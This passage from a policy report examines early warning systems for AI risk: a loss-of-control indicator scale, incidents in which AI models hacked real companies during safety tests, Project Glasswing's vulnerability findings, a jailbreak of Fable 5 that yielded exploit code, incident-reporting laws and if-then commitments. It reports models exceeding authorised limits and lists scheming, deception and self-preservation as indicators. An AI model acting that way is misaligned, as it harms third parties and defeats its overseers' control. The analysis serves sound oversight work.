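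OpenAI also ran the automated review system from its products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but the system's false alarm rate on harmless runs matters just as much, because a system that flagged everything would pass the same test.

### Indicators and warning

Intelligence analysts have long had to warn of attacks by people who hide their plans. In one method, called indications and warning, they first list what an adversary would probably do before attacking, such as moving fuel towards a border. Each item is an *indicator*, and evidence that it has happened is an *indication*. As indications accumulate, analysts raise the warning level.

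Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method to the danger that an AI system exceeds its authorised limits and people can no longer stop it or undo the results. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The warning levels are:

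| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, with large-scale harm |

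An indicator can predict harm only if harm follows more often when it is present than when it is absent. The institute reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research and real use. Recording only whether they are present is therefore like using a drought trigger that fires every season, which catches every drought but has a Peirce score of zero. The frequency and severity of the behaviour could be more informative, and the levels are meant to capture them.

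Level 4 of the scale can include harm that has already happened, and Level 5 always does. Levels 1 to 3 could give some lead time, but there is no record of how often problems at those levels have led to anything worse. For now, the scale is more useful for describing how far a problem has spread than for predicting what will happen next.

The Hugging Face break-in is also hard to place on the scale. Its start in a controlled test suggests Level 1, but the measurable harm it caused to another company suggests Level 4. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), co-author Ritika Verma said that the difference between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. They could in this case, which would put it at Level 3 or below. If analysts disagree this much about a past event, they cannot use the levels to trigger a response.

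Anthropic's incidents offer limited evidence that milder reckless behaviour can precede serious incidents. The company had reported such behaviour in earlier models, but its pre-release checks did not show that anything so serious was likely. In a simulation it later built of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. If developers published such rates before each release and then counted the incidents, they could learn whether the rates predict harm.

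### What developers have to report

Legal duties to report AI incidents are new, and the deadlines differ.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
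| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply.

These deadlines shorten the time between discovering an incident and reporting it, but not the time to discovery. The EU code's deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly one day after learning this, well within the code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, but ten days after the break-in began.

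The definitions also leave out many useful warnings. California's law covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most of the 2026 test incidents probably fall outside these categories. Google chose not to publish its three incidents because Gemini had stopped when it identified the companies as real, according to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*. Other developers could still have learned from them that the test setup was faulty.

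The United States has no equivalent federal law. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure rules that would cover tests of frontier models. That same month, in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency proposed a government council that would meet weekly to review incidents and near misses.

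Even a report that arrives on time may not warn other developers, because California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public announcement. If Anthropic had depended on an annual summary, the same faulty tests could have continued for months.

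## Acting on warnings about AI

A warning about an AI model helps only if someone who receives it has the authority, money and time to act. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that it should not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws and no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 7 April it began Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

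### Project Glasswing

The hazard was a wave of attacks by people using models as capable as Mythos Preview. The lead time would end when such a model became available without strong safeguards. Before then, someone had to find each software flaw, confirm it, write a patch and get users to install it.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 large launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, so most of the support went to running the model rather than to the people who check and repair code.

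Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table shows what stage the serious flaws in those projects had reached.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rates a flaw as serious | 6,202 |
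| Security experts check it | 1,752 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,587 |
| They confirm that it is serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers (including some unchecked flaws) | 530 |
| The maintainers patch it | 75 |

The model did the first step, and people did most of the later work. Few flaws had been patched, partly because many of the reports were recent. Maintainers also told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

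Organisations that control their own code acted much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using a weaker, publicly available Anthropic model on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations could assign staff to the work, which projects run by volunteers cannot do.

The backlog grew over the following months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's open-source findings rose from 23,019 in May to 37,966 by 2 November, while its public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. The ledger probably undercounts repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in early September the ledger listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421.

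*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) had shown 97 patches on 22 May. Maintainers were therefore patching about three flaws a day. At that pace, it would take them about five years to patch the 5,500 verified flaws that Anthropic's open-source scans found between April and October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives that figure and reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own work by July. Neither figure measures how many flaws had been repaired.

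### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. OpenAI was already close. Its GPT-5.5, also from April, completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts, half as many as Mythos Preview. By July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done better in the same simulation than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's forecast could still prove right, because it was about many companies and OpenAI is only one. But defenders who took it to mean that they had at least six months to prepare would have been wrong within two months.

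Models with downloadable weights matter more for the lead time, because users can remove the safeguards and developers cannot withdraw the models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of these models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025. If that gap held, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

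One serious flaw can be repaired well within four months. Maintainers take two weeks on average to write the patch, and researchers conventionally wait about another 45 days before publishing details, so that users can install it. When there are thousands of flaws, the time depends on how many people are available to work on them. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that defenders might have needed only a few weeks, which is plausible for Mozilla but not for open-source projects. They also note that the White House reportedly delayed wider access to Mythos, partly because computing power was short. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the project on 2 June, eight weeks after it began.

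### What sceptics dispute

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. His view of Mythos has some support. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

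Claude also overrated the danger of the flaws it found. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude had classed 91.5% as serious, while maintainers classed only 51.3% as serious. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck attributed 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two.

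The low number of attacks could mean that the flaws were of little use to criminals, or that maintainers fixed them first. As with the predicted famine in Somalia, the count alone is not enough to tell whether the warning was needless or successful. If Schneier is right that other models can find flaws just as well, Mythos Preview was less exceptional, but defenders had even less time.

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

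On 2 June, the US government issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and makes its measures subject to available funds.

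A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Thirty days is enough to test a model and write some patches, but not for most users to install them. The trusted partners would have more time before a public release, though the order does not specify how much.

The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. The government launched it in July as Gold Eagle, housed in the Treasury Department, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle addresses the part of the system that Glasswing had found weakest. However, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse would use existing authorities and resources, and GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* points out that companies have to trust it enough to share what they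 find.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials finished the review framework in early August. The administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune (2026), so the public does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Secrecy may stop developers from tuning a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from counting hits and false alarms.

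### The order to withdraw Fable 5

The government forced a model off the market ten days after ruling out compulsory licensing. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners.

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
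| 11 June, evening | Amazon shows officials a report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order barring access by any foreign national, including its own staff |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
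| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone. The US government's order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards is called a *jailbreak*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight other models the company tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response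 was disproportionate. She said the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask.

In the government's view, Anthropic had been overconfident. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. At least five other companies had also called officials. An official said the government needed to harden its own defences before anyone released a model at the level of Mythos.

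If the fear was that the public would gain access to Mythos-level hacking, the available evidence suggests a false alarm. Acting on an uncertain report can still be right when the possible loss is large, but withdrawing a model from all its users is a disruptive first step. Officials could have first asked whether weaker models produced the same result. Anthropic eventually trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

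Unlike officials in Valencia, who acted too late on a good warning, officials in Washington acted within about a day. They had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify action. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting one. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If the government adopted such a scale, it could set a different response for each level.

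Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that abrupt decisions could also lead to fewer warnings. A company that discovers a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to tell a government that could shut the model down the same evening.

### If-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer states in advance what measure it will take if a model reaches a certain capability. These commitments are the AI counterpart of the triggers in anticipatory action. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that they are attractive because they settle who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when the capability will arrive.

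Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider a delay mainly if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk and published a list of safety goals.

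Anthropic's reasons were that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

This last argument has some merit. If a rival is three months behind, a company that pauses for six months delays the dangerous capability by only three. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol was about three months. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and the commitment mattered most when it would be hard to keep. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

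The drought plan in Honduras avoided much of this difficulty because a UN fund paid for the response and the agencies lost nothing by acting. An AI developer, however, bears the cost of acting on its own trigger, judges whether a model has reached it, and can rewrite it. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces the commitments. Commitments that cost the developer less may last longer. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public for two months after dropping its pledge to pause, but it could keep training new models in the meantime.

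### Three designs for a warning system

In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) propose a national clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI capabilities. They divide the work among *finders*, such as developers and outside testers; *coordinators*, who sort the reports and pass them on; and *defenders*, who can reduce the danger. A Commerce Department office with 15 staff and an annual budget of $8 million would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Separate working groups would plan the response to each type of threat.

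Gold Eagle resembles this plan but handles reports of software flaws, whereas the clearinghouse would have handled reports of AI models' abilities. The difference matters because defenders could have learned from one report about Mythos Preview that they should prepare for tens of thousands of reports about software. The 2024 budget would cover sorting the reports about AI models but not repairing the software flaws. The proposal also relied on mandatory reporting under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

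In an August 2026 article in Oman Observer, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency proposed a weekly risks council of company leaders and security officials. Each week they would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent signals is, and what they should do if it is true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more tests or convene an emergency response. She says this needs no new law.

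Such a council would have met at least six times between OpenAI's first warning sign and the Hugging Face break-in. It could have helped only if OpenAI had brought it signals that OpenAI's leaders had not understood. Looking for the most dangerous explanation every week would also produce many false alarms. The council could limit the harm from these by giving each explanation a probability and checking later how often the explanations were right.

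Mengesha and colleagues instead start with how a government would respond. They cite the UK's risk register, which ranked pandemic influenza as the top threat from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. The researchers propose describing a wide range of possible AI crises, without ranking them by likelihood, and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented computers, who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what legal power would that agency need to switch the computers off?

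In a small trial, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the most scenarios. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of them, compared with 32% for restricting a model's deployment. The researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, so the figures only illustrate the method. Leaving out probabilities avoids false precision but makes it hard to decide how much to spend on any one capability.

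| Part of a warning system | Clearinghouse | Weekly council | Response planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Working groups check reported threats | Weekly assessment of plausible explanations | Broad set of scenarios |
| Monitoring | Developers and outside testers report | Companies and intelligence agencies share signals | None of its own |
| Communication | Coordinators pass reports to defenders | One official receives the assessment | Plans say whom to consult |
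| Capacity to respond | Working groups make plans | The official can order tests and an emergency response | Identifies missing powers and resources |

The three could work together, since each is strongest where another is weak. None funds the response itself, such as patching open-source software. Defences against biological threats would need that funding much earlier. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and screening of DNA orders take far longer to prepare than a software patch, so a government that waits for a dangerous model would probably be too late.

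### Whether advanced AI will have a fire alarm

All these designs assume that people will recognise a serious warning when it comes. In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they will not recognise one about AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When each sat with two actors who ignored it, only 10% did. People saw that the others were calm and stayed calm themselves. A fire alarm helps more by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving, than by giving evidence of a fire.

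Yudkowsky expected no event to produce general agreement that it was time to prepare for advanced AI. Each new achievement would impress some experts, while others would explain why it did not count. He also argued that people could not rely on those closest to the work to predict its timing. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who waited for general agreement would prepare too late.

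The researcher Katja Grace replied in 2021 that people often overcome this kind of paralysis without an alarm. They have years to discuss AI, whereas people in a smoky room have minutes, and a few who speak up early can make it easier for others to do so. Another reply is that governments and developers could create an alarm by agreeing in advance on a test result that would serve as one. Mengesha and colleagues caution that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can itself block action.

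The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Mythos Preview prompted an administration that had opposed most AI regulation to issue an executive order within two months. Even David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser and a critic of AI "doomers", conceded that the cyber risks were "more on the real side". So a warning about a specific danger can persuade people who do not share a general fear of AI. But security experts disagreed about whether Mythos was exceptional, and the government moved from voluntary review to a ban and back in a month.

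None of this amounts to an agreed alarm for advanced AI as a whole, though that does not prove there will never be one. The NSA's threshold is perhaps the closest, since it is a test result fixed in advance that leads to a known procedure. But only a few people know where the threshold lies, so reaching it would not tell anyone else that it is time to act.
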